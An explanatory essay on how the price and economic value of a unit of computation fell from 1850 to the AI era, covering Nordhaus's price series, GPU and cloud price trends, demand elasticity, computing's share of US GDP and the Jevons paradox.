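# How the economic value of a unit of computation fell as computing grew, and what that history says about AI compute

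## What it means for a unit of computation to lose value

The value of a unit of computation is the money that one elementary calculation by a machine earns, or its usefulness to the person who wants it done. The first electronic computers, in the 1940s, calculated the flight of artillery shells and the physics of the hydrogen bomb, while most processors today show video or are idle.

An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding two numbers. In AI work the usual unit is the FLOP, an operation on numbers with decimal points. Compute is the capacity to perform operations, or the operations themselves, treated as an input to production like electricity in a factory. The value of an operation can mean its price, the revenue it brings in, its marginal value or its average value. These four quantities can change at very different rates, and much confusion about the history of computing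 comes from mistaking one for another.

### Price, revenue, marginal value, average value

The price of an operation is the cost of buying or renting the hardware time that performs it. A computer's price alone is a poor guide to this, because if this year's machine costs the same as last year's and does twice the work, the price of an operation has halved. For this reason, the economist William Nordhaus insists on constant-quality prices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reports that by his estimate an operation became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006.

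Revenue per unit of compute is the money a seller earns from its product, divided by the compute used to make it. Suppose a company rents a GPU (a chip that does many calculations at once, first for graphics and now also for AI) for $2 an hour, and earns $5 from the text an AI model generates on it in that hour. The price of an hour of compute is $2, and the revenue from it is $5. The $3 difference has to cover staff, research and profit, and it shrinks when rivals can rent the same chips and run equally good models.

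Marginal value is the worth of the last and least valuable operation to its user. Average value is the total worth of all operations to their users, divided by the number of operations. The two can differ widely. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, describes a man who would buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings a pound, a second if the price fell to 14 shillings, and so on down to a seventh at 2 shillings. The table gives his purchases at each price, and the averages are calculated from them.

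| Price per pound, and worth of the last pound (shillings) | Pounds bought | Spending | Total worth | Average worth per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 14 | 2 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 44 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 54 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 57 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 59 | 8.4 |

At 2 shillings a pound, the man pays 14 shillings for tea that is worth 59 to him. The extra 45 is his consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Between the third row and the last, the value of the last pound he buys falls by four fifths, and the merchant's revenue falls by more than half. The average value of a pound falls by less than half, and the total value rises. Someone who saw only the merchant's accounts would conclude that tea was becoming less important.

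Marshall makes the same point with salt. Few people would pay much for another pound of it because they already have as much as they want, but its total value to them is very great, as they would discover if they had to go without. We therefore can't infer much about how much a good matters from its low marginal value. A typical processor now spends its time on video, which is evidence of what one more unit of computation is worth, but not of what all computing is worth.

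### The demand curve

The demand curve for computation ranks every use people have for it in a year by the most its user would pay per operation. Each use can be drawn as a bar whose height is that maximum price and whose width is the number of operations it takes, with the tallest bars on the left. Bomb design is at the far left, with a bar that is very tall and, by modern standards, very thin. Video is far to the right, with a low, wide bar, because it takes an enormous number of operations and each one adds almost no value. With millions of users, the tops of the bars merge into a smooth line that slopes downward.

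The ranking is by willingness to pay, which is different from any deeper importance. Marshall observes that a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work through heavier rain than a clerk on £300, though the ride costs both of them twopence. A weapons laboratory ranks first partly because a government funds it.

The going price of an operation is a horizontal line on the chart, flat because one more buyer does not noticeably raise the cost of computing at a given state of technology. A user gains by buying as long as the next calculation is worth more than the price, and stops where the line crosses the curve, because any further calculation would be worth less than it costs. Businesses follow the same rule, with expected profit in place of enjoyment. When the price drops, uses that were not worth the money before become worth it, and the marginal value of an operation falls with the price. This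 happens without any change in people's tastes, and the old uses keep all their value.

How far the quantity responds depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε: the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Economists often assume that ε is the same at every point, which gives the curve

p = A·Q^(−1/ε)

where p is the price, Q the number of operations bought in a year, and A a constant that fixes how far out the curve lies. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that the percentage change in Q is always −ε times the percentage change in p, as Marcott (2015), in *Constant Price Elasticity of Demand*, sets out.

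Two results follow. Solving for the quantity gives Q = (A/p)^ε, so total spending is

pQ = A^ε · p^(1−ε)

If ε is above 1, the exponent on p is negative, and spending rises as the price falls. If ε is exactly 1, spending stays the same whatever the price. If ε is below 1, spending falls with the price.

The second result concerns average value. The total worth of all operations is the area under the curve from zero to Q, and for ε above 1 that area equals pQ·ε/(ε−1). Dividing by Q gives

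average value = p·ε/(ε−1)

With ε = 1.2, the average operation is worth six times its price, so buyers receive a surplus of five times what they spend. Both multiples stay the same as the price changes, so average value falls in proportion to price. This result doesn't hold when ε is 1 or less, because the formula then implies that buyers would pay such absurd sums for the very first operations that the area under the curve is infinite. We can still calculate how much buyers gain when the price falls from one level to another.

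If the price of an operation falls a hundredfold and the elasticity of demand ε is 1.2, the quantity bought rises by a factor of 100^1.2, or about 250, and total spending rises about 2.5-fold. If ε is 0.5, the quantity rises only tenfold and total spending falls to a tenth. Spending per operation is just the price, so it falls a hundredfold whether the industry's revenue grows or shrinks. Buyers gain in both cases, and even when ε is 0.5 their surplus grows by 1.8 times what they originally spent.

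Constant elasticity is a simplifying assumption, and Marshall doubted that real demand behaves that way. He held that elasticity is high at high prices and fades as the price falls, until buyers have all they want. In his example of a tea drinker, spending rises as the price falls to 10 shillings, then declines as the price falls further. He thought elasticity lasts longest for goods with many uses, such as water. People need water first for drinking, then for cooking and then for washing, though even water loses its elasticity when it is nearly free. Computation has more uses than water, so one would expect its elasticity to fade late, but the theory doesn't predict when.

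### Moving along the curve and shifting it

The discussion so far assumes a fixed list of uses for computation. When computation gets cheaper, buyers move along the demand curve to less valuable uses that were already on the list. An invention such as the first spreadsheet program adds a new use, so people want more computation at the same price and the whole curve shifts to the right. Marshall uses the phrase "an increase in demand" only for this kind of shift.

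Movements along the demand curve and shifts of the curve are harder to tell apart than the diagram suggests. People in 1960 would surely have paid something to watch any film at home whenever they liked, so one could put video streaming on the 1960 curve as a use that was far too expensive at the 1960 price. But nobody then knew how to compress video well enough to send it over a network, and the network did not exist, so one could also count streaming as a shift. Cheap operations also encourage people to invent uses for them, so a movement along the curve can lead to a shift.

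A falling price does not show whether buyers have moved further down a fixed list of uses or the list has grown, because in both cases they buy until the last operation is worth only its price. Quantity data may not settle the question either. Suppose again that the price has fallen a hundredfold and the quantity has risen 250-fold. A fixed demand curve with an elasticity of 1.2 would explain this, but so would an elasticity of 0.5, which accounts for a tenfold rise, combined with new uses that multiplied demand by 25 at every price. If the price falls another hundredfold and no new uses appear, spending will rise 2.5-fold under the first explanation and drop to a tenth under the second. This matters for AI because many forecasts assume that companies can keep reinvesting the earnings from their compute in more compute, which works only if those earnings hold up as operations get cheaper.

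Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, pointed out that a line fitted to past prices and quantities may not have the slope of the true demand curve, because what the line traces depends on how much supply and demand have each varied. In computing, supply has varied enormously, which helps trace the demand curve. But new uses also accumulated year after year while the price fell, so the data mix their effect on consumption with the effect of lower prices. Marshall saw the same problem with petroleum. Few people were ready to burn it when it first became plentiful, and lamps only slowly became familiar in every class of household, so crediting the lower price with the whole increase in consumption would overstate its effect.

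The economist Robert Gordon argued in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000) that the supply of computer power had been moving down a nearly fixed demand curve. By his account, users were reaching "ever-lower marginal utility uses" at an unprecedented speed, and the greatest benefits of computers already lay in the past. He also tested whether the internet had shifted the demand curve outward. If it had, the quantity of computer power should have grown faster after 1995 relative to the fall in its price. In the American data, prices fell faster and quantity grew faster, but the relation between the two barely changed. Gordon concluded that the spread of the internet was a by-product of cheaper computing.

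The test is sensible, but it assumes that elasticity would have stayed constant without the web. If elasticity declines, as Marshall expected, new uses arriving just fast enough to offset the decline would also leave the relation between price and quantity unchanged. Gordon's figures cannot distinguish this case from one in which elasticity was constant and the web added no demand. In a later paper, Gordon gave demand a larger role, arguing that it had grown unsustainably fast in the late 1990s for several temporary reasons, including that the web "could only be invented once".

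The remaining factor is the arrival of new uses. Epoch AI illustrates this with mobile phones. A first phone is worth a good deal to its owner, but a second adds little because a person can use only one at a time, so spending levels off once nearly everyone has one. New products and new kinds of software can make spending grow again. Epoch AI argues that computing should not grow to be a large part of the economy unless these arrive very quickly or matter an unusual amount.

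## How far the price of an operation has fallen

Price is the easiest of the four quantities to trace back in time, because buyers recorded what they paid and engineers recorded how fast the machines ran. The longest series, which Nordhaus compiled from 253 devices, runs from a clerk working by hand around 1850 to the personal computers of 2006.

### Building the series

A price series should track the same good over time, but the work people want from computers has changed. Office clerks in 1900 wanted additions for their ledgers, while households in 2006 wanted email and web pages. An ideal index would follow the cost of every task and weight each one by its importance to users. Nordhaus found almost no data on either, so for each era he compared the speeds of machines on a set of tasks they could do, then linked these comparisons into one chain.

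Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, sets the speed of hand calculation at one "computation per second", the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. A computation in his sense is therefore only a fraction of an addition. For mechanical calculators he compares addition times, and if a machine could only add, he counts a multiplication as a series of additions. To link these devices to electronic ones, he uses a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec that divides the information handled in an operation by the time the operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For computers from the 1940s to about 1975 he relies on Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who also counted the time a machine spent on input and output. Nordhaus reports that Knight took his mix of operations from 100 scientific problems and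 nine commercial programs that ran on IBM machines.

For later computers the measure is a benchmark, a fixed suite of programs that engineers time on different machines. The suite for the newest ones includes a chess program, a word processor and a weather model. Reference machines link the different measures. The VAX 11-780, which the industry treats as a one-MIPS machine, comes out at about 150 million times the computing power of a person with a pencil.

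Errors could build up in a chained index this long. To check, the economist Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. By this test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the index's figure of 410 billion, though the test covered only simple arithmetic.

Cost is simpler to calculate. Nordhaus counts 10 per cent of a machine's price each year as interest and another 10 per cent as depreciation, spreads the total over 2,000 hours of use, and adds running costs. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before running costs. For many early computers, the records give rents directly. The Shape of Code's blog post *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) describes Knight's two datasets, of 225 and 63 computers, which list each machine's operations per second and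 how many seconds of its time a dollar would rent.

Nordhaus then adjusts the cost for inflation, in 2006 dollars, and also divides it by the wage to find how long someone would have to work to pay for the computation. The figure of 2,000 hours matters for everything later in the series, because a machine that runs for a tenth of that time costs about ten times as much per operation performed.

### A million computations at three dates

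His tables give enough to follow one job, a million computations, through the whole period.

| Who or what does the job | Computations per second | Time taken | Cost (2006 dollars) | Working time that pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, about 1850 | 1 | 278 hours | 458 | 278 hours |
| Median computer, 1950s | 118,000 | 8.5 seconds | 0.76 | 4 minutes |
| Median computer, 2000–2006 | 839 billion | about a millionth of a second | 0.000000000137 | 30 billionths of a second |

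The clerk's cost is his wage, which works out at $1.65 an hour in 2006 money. The 1950s computer cost about $320 an hour but finished the job in seconds. The printed table gives its cost for the job as $76.40, which must be a misprint for 76 cents, because the same row equates that cost to four minutes of labour, and $76.40 for four minutes would imply a wage of over $1,000 an hour. With the median computer of 2000–2006, a dollar paid for more than seven billion such jobs.

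In his summary, Nordhaus estimates that computing improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion over a century and a half, depending on the measure. His table gives a factor of 2 trillion for raw speed, 7 trillion for cost in constant dollars and 73 trillion for cost in labour time. The labour-time figure is the largest because wages rose about tenfold after inflation over the same period.

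Hardly any of the fall in price happened before the Second World War. A 1909 test by Burroughs, which made adding machines, found that a clerk with a calculator was six times as fast as one without. The median machine of 1900–1939 did a million computations for about a fifth of what they had cost by hand in 1850. Nordhaus puts the gains of that era at around 3 per cent a year, close to the average for the whole economy. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

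The trend then broke, most likely in 1944 according to a statistical test, although the data are not precise enough to rule out the years on either side. The next table shows his estimated rates as the time the price took to halve.

| Period | Price of a computation halved every |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no measurable trend |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
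| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Compounded from 1945, these rates make the price fall by a factor of nearly three trillion. For comparison, the price of electricity relative to wages halved about every twelve years in the half-century after its introduction. Nordhaus could not explain why the fall in the price of computation slowed around the 1970s. One smooth line through the whole period would hide this slowdown, and anyone who projected the 1975–1985 rate forward would have missed most of the fall that followed.

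### Processors, graphics chips and the cloud since 2000

The Nordhaus series ends just as chip design was changing. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power per unit of chip area. When that stopped working, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers began putting several processing units, or cores, on one chip. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022 by matching the prices of central processors (CPUs) to their scores on the SPEC benchmarks, the same family that Nordhaus used. It also adds GPUs and rented cloud machines.

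They state their rates of decline in base-10 logarithms, so a reader has to multiply them by 2.3 to compare them with his. Halving times can be compared without this conversion.

| Period | CPUs | GPUs | CPUs and GPUs combined | Official US chip price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | – | 1.5–1.6 years | 12 years |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 3.0–3.3 years | 14 years |
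| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years | 3.6–16 years | 22 years |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computing slowed from the mid-2010s "but not earlier". But in their own price estimates, the halving time for CPUs more than doubled after 2005, and including GPUs barely changes the figure for 2005–2015. The date matters because they want to show that computing did not cause the productivity slowdown that began in many countries in the mid-2000s. Their claim holds better for the SPEC "rate" score, which measures how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. Rate kept improving at its old pace until about 2015, while "speed", the time needed for a single task, improved more slowly after 2005, because extra cores help only with work that can run in parallel.

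The average for 2015–2022 also combines opposite trends. The price of CPU computation kept falling on three of the four benchmarks, but on the fourth, single-task speed with floating-point numbers, it rose by about 15 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton attribute the rise partly to demand from AI and other heavy users and partly to the chip shortages of the pandemic.

The combined column has a wide range because nobody knows what share of the world's computing ran on GPUs, and its estimates assume different shares. If the share was 1 per cent in 2006 and grew by 10 per cent a year, GPUs hardly affect the combined price, which halved every 16 years after 2015. If the share grew by 30 per cent a year, reaching half of all computing by 2022, the combined price halved every 3.6 years.

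Cloud prices show the effect of competition among sellers, which chip prices do not. Coyle and Hampton tracked the hourly rent of two popular types of Amazon machine in Britain, adjusted for hardware speed. The adjusted price fell fastest around late 2013, when new sellers entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s.

For AI, the relevant price is that of GPUs and similar chips, which most charts show as the operations per second that a dollar of hardware can perform. A standard example is Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Ponce, who redrew the chart, puts the best value available at about 500 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 and over 50 billion in 2022. That hundredfold gain means performance per dollar doubled about every two years.

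Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It grew by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. This is faster than the GPU trend for 2015–2022 and slower than Nordhaus's figures for 1985–2006. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the three-year average largely reflects one change of product. The pace is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, which gives it 37 times the performance per dollar.

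These are purchase prices, and rents can move differently, as they did in 2026 when rents for AI chips rose. The figures also mix two kinds of price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those it uses roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e has two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 on these figures, but some of that advantage arises because the GB300's price includes the chip designer's margin and the TPU's doesn't.

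### Specifications, measured performance and official statistics

A statistician can price computation from a machine's specifications, its speed on real work, or an official price index, and these methods give different estimates.

Specifications are the easiest measure of performance to collect. Many older charts use MIPS, which is essentially the clock rate divided by the number of clock ticks an instruction takes. Nordhaus compares this to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed and fuel economy, since it ignores both what the instruction does and how long a number it handles. GPU charts have a similar weakness because they use the peak speed in the manufacturer's data sheet, which a chip reaches only if memory can supply numbers fast enough. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that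 the peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took about 3.3 years to double. Over a decade, peak speed would grow more than a hundredfold and memory about eightfold. For work that waits on memory, the data-sheet price per operation therefore falls much faster than the actual price.

The choice of benchmark also matters, though less. Nordhaus compared 30 personal computers that had been scored on two benchmark suites, and found that performance per dollar improved by 38 per cent a year on one and 24 per cent on the other. Neither suite weights its tasks by their importance to users.

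Official statistics show the slowest fall. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals halved every three to four years, after allowing for general inflation. The price of computer power in the Nordhaus series halved about every 1.4 years. Over those 35 years, the official index fell by a factor of around a thousand, and the Nordhaus price fell by a factor of around fifty million.

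He gives two reasons for the gap. The first is that government statisticians use hedonic indexes, which estimate the worth of each feature of a computer, such as its memory or disk, from price differences between models, and the official indexes contained no direct measure of performance. The second, which he calls more important, is that computers have become much more than calculators. In late 2005 an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price went on things like the disk, the case and the software. But his own rough calculation suggests that leaving out these extras would speed up the fall in price by only about three percentage points a year, so most of the gap must come from measuring components instead of performance.

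None of the three is simply wrong. Measuring how much more equipment American offices bought requires the official index, extras included. Measured performance is the better guide to the price of an operation.

### Errors in copied tables

Many charts of computing prices reuse each other's data, so they are less independent than they look. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared four long series and found that two of them drew largely on Moravec's figures. Nordhaus had started from Moravec's figures, found some of them inaccurate, and went back to original sources to check them. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports an incorrect entry for a 2001 server in another widely reused table, by Koh and Magee, and Magee confirmed the error.

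AI Impacts called Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware for a billion floating-point operations per second "dubious". Many entries lacked citations. The researchers spent half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 figure and failed. The figure was less than a tenth of any price they could find.

They also objected that the vertical axis in a 2001 version of the Nordhaus paper seemed to be wrong by a factor of about ten million. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) repeats the warning but does not resolve the discrepancy. The cause may be a difference in units. The 2007 tables give the cost of performing a million computations, while Moravec's figures and most GPU charts give the price of a machine that can perform a million computations every second. If a machine's yearly cost is 20 per cent of its price and it is used for 2,000 hours a year, the second number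 is 36 million times the first, about the size of the gap. If the 2001 figures use the same units as the 2007 tables, the data are sound and only the axis label is misleading. Either way, a reader who copies a number from one series into another without checking the units can be wrong by a factor of millions.

### Are these the same operations?

AI chips usually work with shorter numbers than ordinary computers do. Scientific work normally uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits, while AI systems often use 16-bit numbers, which carry about three. Nvidia's newest chips also support 6-bit and 4-bit formats. Sixteen bits was not short by the standards of the 1950s, when the Whirlwind I, an early American computer, used numbers of that length. But Knight's formula scores a machine by its word length minus seven, so it would give a 4-bit operation no value.

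Whether a 16-bit operation can replace a longer one depends on the buyer. An AI company can use cheaper 16-bit multiplications because neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, but a physicist simulating an explosion often cannot. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance on Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years. Performance at 64 bits grew more slowly because Nvidia gave 64-bit units a lower priority, doubling every 2.05 to 3.79 years depending on the chips counted. Chip prices doubled about every five years, so the 16-bit performance that a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years, and the 64-bit performance every three and a half years at best.

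Comparing chips that use different number formats exaggerates progress. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes GPU performance as doubling about every year, but it compares older chips working at 16 bits with newer ones working at 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and note that number formats cannot keep shrinking. Studies can also understate progress. Since 2017 Nvidia's chips have had tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and some studies that did not group tensor-core operations with other operations found progress 26 to 37 percentage points a year slower. Tensor-core operations are cheap partly because they are inflexible. The first tensor cores did 64 multiplications and additions in one clock cycle, all of them part of a single matrix product, whereas a programmer in the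 1950s could use each multiplication for anything.

Epoch AI accounts for precision by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each, so halving the length of the numbers brings no gain by itself. This resembles Moravec's idea of measuring information. By this count, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, or about 88 billion 16-bit operations per second. At the interest and depreciation that Nordhaus assumed, a dollar of rent would pay for about three billion billion 16-bit operations. His rough ratio of 475 computations to one FLOP would make computation about 200,000 times cheaper than on his median computer of 2000–2006. That figure is unreliable because it compares the peak speed of a bare chip, on short numbers, with the measured speed of a complete computer.

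Even among conventional computers, how far the price has fallen depends heavily on the kind of operation. AI Impacts cites a 2008 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and floating-point operations per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 60 years, those rates would multiply instructions per dollar by about 50 billion and floating-point operations per dollar by about 60 million.

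A price index can also understate the fall. Nobody could have bought a flight simulation in 1900 at any price, and Nordhaus argues that an index based on today's tasks would have fallen even faster than his. These biases don't put the enormous fall since 1945 in doubt, since even the lowest of these estimates is a factor of tens of millions, but they matter more over short periods. If an AI company moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and sells the same answers at the same price, it may perform just as many operations on cheaper hardware. Its revenue per operation then stays the same while its revenue per bit-operation doubles.

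## How spending on computing responded

As the price of an operation fell steeply, American spending on computing rose for about forty years to a modest share of the economy, then slipped back.

### Computing's share of GDP

Matthew Barnett traced this history in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Computers were a negligible part of the American economy in 1959. By 2000, spending on computing infrastructure had reached about 1 per cent of GDP. It fell after the dot-com crash, and Barnett puts all spending on computing hardware at about 0.6 per cent of GDP when he wrote.

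His figure for 2000 agrees with a separate figure from the late 1990s. Leonard reported in *Computers and Productivity in the Information Economy* that businesses were investing $230 billion a year in information technology equipment, and that computers and their peripherals made up more than 40 per cent of this. That is more than $92 billion, or about 1 per cent of an American economy then worth around $9 trillion.

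Spending on computers fell from 1 per cent of US GDP in 2000 to 0.6 per cent in 2024, but because the economy had grown, Americans spent about as much after adjusting for inflation. They spent about $100 billion in 2000, or roughly $165 billion in 2024 prices, and about $175 billion in 2024. The 2024 spending bought at least a hundred times as much computation.

The 0.6 per cent figure is out of date, because Barnett wrote early in the AI build-out. About $120 billion a year of extra hardware spending would bring the share back to 1 per cent. The largest technology companies have since raised their yearly budgets by much more than that, so the share has very probably passed its 2000 peak, even though some of the money pays for buildings and data centres abroad.

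### Substitute, then complement

Barnett explains the rise and fall of computing's share of spending with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, computing is a gross substitute for other goods, and its share rises when it gets cheaper because buyers purchase enough extra to outweigh the lower price. If the elasticity is below 1, computing is a gross complement, and its share falls because buyers purchase more but not enough to make up for the lower price. Barnett thinks computing was a gross substitute in its early decades and later became a gross complement, possibly because consumer markets were saturated.

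Suppose people divide their money between computing and everything else, with a constant elasticity of substitution σ. Then

spending on computing / spending on everything else = B·p^(1−σ)

where p is the price of an operation relative to other goods and B is a constant that reflects how much people want computing. The price elasticity of demand ε is almost the same number as σ when computing takes only a small share s of all spending, because ε = σ − s(σ − 1). With σ at 1.2 and s at 1 per cent, ε is 1.198.

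Barnett gives no value for σ, but his figures for computing's share of GDP, combined with the price data, give a rough one. Nordhaus's halving times imply that the price of computation fell about 200-million-fold between 1959 and 2000. If computing's share of GDP rose a hundredfold over that period, σ was about 1.24, and if it rose only tenfold, σ was about 1.12. Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that the price fell a further 100- to 400-fold between 2000 and 2022. If the share fell from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent in response, σ was about 0.9.

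Computing may have gone from substitute to complement through only a small change in the elasticity of substitution, from a little above 1 to a little below it. Prices were falling so fast that a small gap on either side of 1 was enough to build an industry from nothing or shrink it by two fifths.

These values attribute every change in the share to the price. New uses surely increased demand too, so the true elasticities were lower in both periods. The values also depend on the price index. The official index for computers fell only about three-thousandfold between 1959 and 2000, assuming its later rate also applied back to 1959. With that index and a hundredfold rise in the share, σ is about 1.6. Elasticities for whole computers and for operations are therefore not comparable, and when spending rises the one for whole computers will usually be higher.

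### Did the money move elsewhere?

A competing explanation is that demand for computation never weakened, and spending moved to things that hardware figures leave out, such as cloud services, software and imported devices.

Cloud computing is the best candidate explanation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* (2020) describes how it turned a fixed cost into a marginal one, since a company that would once have bought a server can now rent one by the hour. The cloud provider still has to buy the server, so measured hardware investment falls only if the provider needs less equipment or statisticians miss some of it. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* suggests both may have happened. Providers keep their machines busier than individual businesses did, and they design and assemble some of their own equipment, which the official data may not fully record. If ten companies each owned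 a server that they used a tenth of the time, one shared server could in principle do all their work, and hardware spending would fall by nine tenths with no change in the computation done.

The Technology Policy Institute cites estimates of 2017 cloud revenue that range from just under $150 billion to about $180 billion. At 0.6 per cent of GDP, American spending on computing hardware that year would have been around $120 billion. The two figures can't be added together, because the cloud figure is probably worldwide and some of that revenue pays for servers that the hardware figure already includes.

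Cloud sharing cannot explain the first drop in computing's share, which began after 2000, because Amazon did not start renting out machines until 2006. It may explain much of the stagnation of the 2010s. The year 2000 was also an unusual starting point, since Gordon argued that temporary causes had inflated demand in the late 1990s.

Imports are a weaker candidate because national accounts treat a computer that an American company buys as investment wherever it was made, and subtract the import in a separate line. Phones and home computers, by contrast, count as household consumption. Barnett describes his measure both as investment in computing infrastructure and as spending on all computing hardware, so it is unclear how much household buying it includes. Software has its own category, and companies that buy more of it may be paying for computation in another form.

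The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Once machines are fully shared, sharing can't save any more money, so hardware spending should follow demand again. If the market for computing is saturated, the share should keep falling each time computing gets cheaper, until new products arrive.

### Estimates of the price elasticity

Other estimates of ε come from narrower markets, where researchers can compare purchases and prices more directly. The table lists them by date, with the rough economy-wide values for comparison.

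| Market | Period | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the US economy, from its share of GDP | 1959–2000 | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Computers owned by large US companies | 1988–1992 | about 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Computation in the US economy, from its share of GDP | 2000–2022 | about 0.9 |
| Amazon cloud rental | 2013 | 1.2 |
| Cloud machines, spare and regular capacity | published 2025 | about 0.5 |
| Cloud machines, by type | published 2026 | 0.63 to 0.94 |

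The values for large companies come from data that Hitt and Brynjolfsson compiled for a different purpose in *The Three Faces of IT Value* (1994), matching a survey of computer spending at 367 large firms to the firms' accounts. Between 1988 and 1992 the price index for computers halved, from 1.43 to 0.70. The firms' stock of computers, valued at constant prices, rose from 1.94 per cent of their value added to 5.73 per cent. If falling prices were the only cause, ε would be about 1.5, or 1.3 after allowing for general inflation. These values are only approximate, because the set of firms changed from year to year and a stock of machines responds to price more slowly than purchases do.

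Companies bought more computers both because prices fell and because they were learning what to do with them. Hitt and Brynjolfsson cite work by Gurbaxani and Mendelson, who found that by the 1980s falling prices accounted for the vast majority of the growth in the number of computers bought. In the earlier mainframe years, when most organisations were getting their first machine, the spread of the idea of using computers probably mattered more than price.

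In *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry*, Stavins estimated demand elasticities for individual personal computer models and found that demand was more elastic for new models and for companies new to the market. These elasticities can't be used to predict total spending on computing, because a maker that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, so its sales can jump even when the total number of computers sold barely changes.

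The same problem affects estimates for cloud services. In *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016) found that companies' demand was extremely inelastic for buying and renting servers but modestly elastic for public clouds, with an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud machines. A company that already owns servers can respond to a cut in cloud prices by moving existing work to the cloud, which raises cloud demand without any increase in computation. The elasticity for all computing could therefore be below 1 even though the elasticity for the cloud was above 1.

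Two more recent studies, listed by Hull and Sattath in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), found lower elasticities. In *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (2026), Jin, Peng and Wang estimated average elasticities of 0.629 to 0.942 for different groups of cloud machines, and found only one category of large customer slightly above 1. In *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (2025), Brand and colleagues estimated about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between regular machines and cheaper spare capacity that the provider can take back. Hull and Sattath warn that none of these studies measures the demand for computation in general.

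The recent estimates describe how existing customers, mostly running the software they already have, react to fairly small price differences, so they can't reliably be extended to very large price declines. If they did hold for a hundredfold fall in price, spending would fall by about a quarter with ε at 0.942 and by more than four fifths at 0.629. Long-run elasticities should be higher, because over decades people invent new products in response to cheaper computing. The economy-wide value of 0.9 after 2000 includes such products and is still below 1.

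### The Jevons paradox

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because factories and railways found so many more uses for the cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

Suppose an improvement lets one unit of a resource do g times as much work, the price of the resource stays the same, and the resource is the only cost. The price of the work falls to 1/g of its old level. With constant elasticity ε, people buy g^ε times as much work, and each unit of work needs 1/g as much of the resource, so

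total use of the resource changes by a factor of g^(ε−1)

Total use rises if ε is above 1, stays the same if it is 1, and falls if it is below 1. The relevant ε is for the work, such as steam power, not for the resource.

The condition is stricter when the resource is only part of the cost. If coal makes up a fraction e of the cost of steam power, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency lowers the price of steam power by only e per cent, so coal use rises only if ε is above 1/e. If electricity were 40 per cent of the cost of running a data centre, more efficient chips would raise total electricity use only if ε were above 2.5. None of the estimates for computing is that high.

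When chips get cheaper, buyers will perform more operations as long as demand responds to price at all, so growth in operations is not evidence of a Jevons effect, though people often treat it as such. Software that needs fewer operations for the same result is a clearer case. If a new program needs a third as many operations per task, total operations rise by about 25 per cent when ε is 1.2 and fall by about 42 per cent when ε is 0.5.

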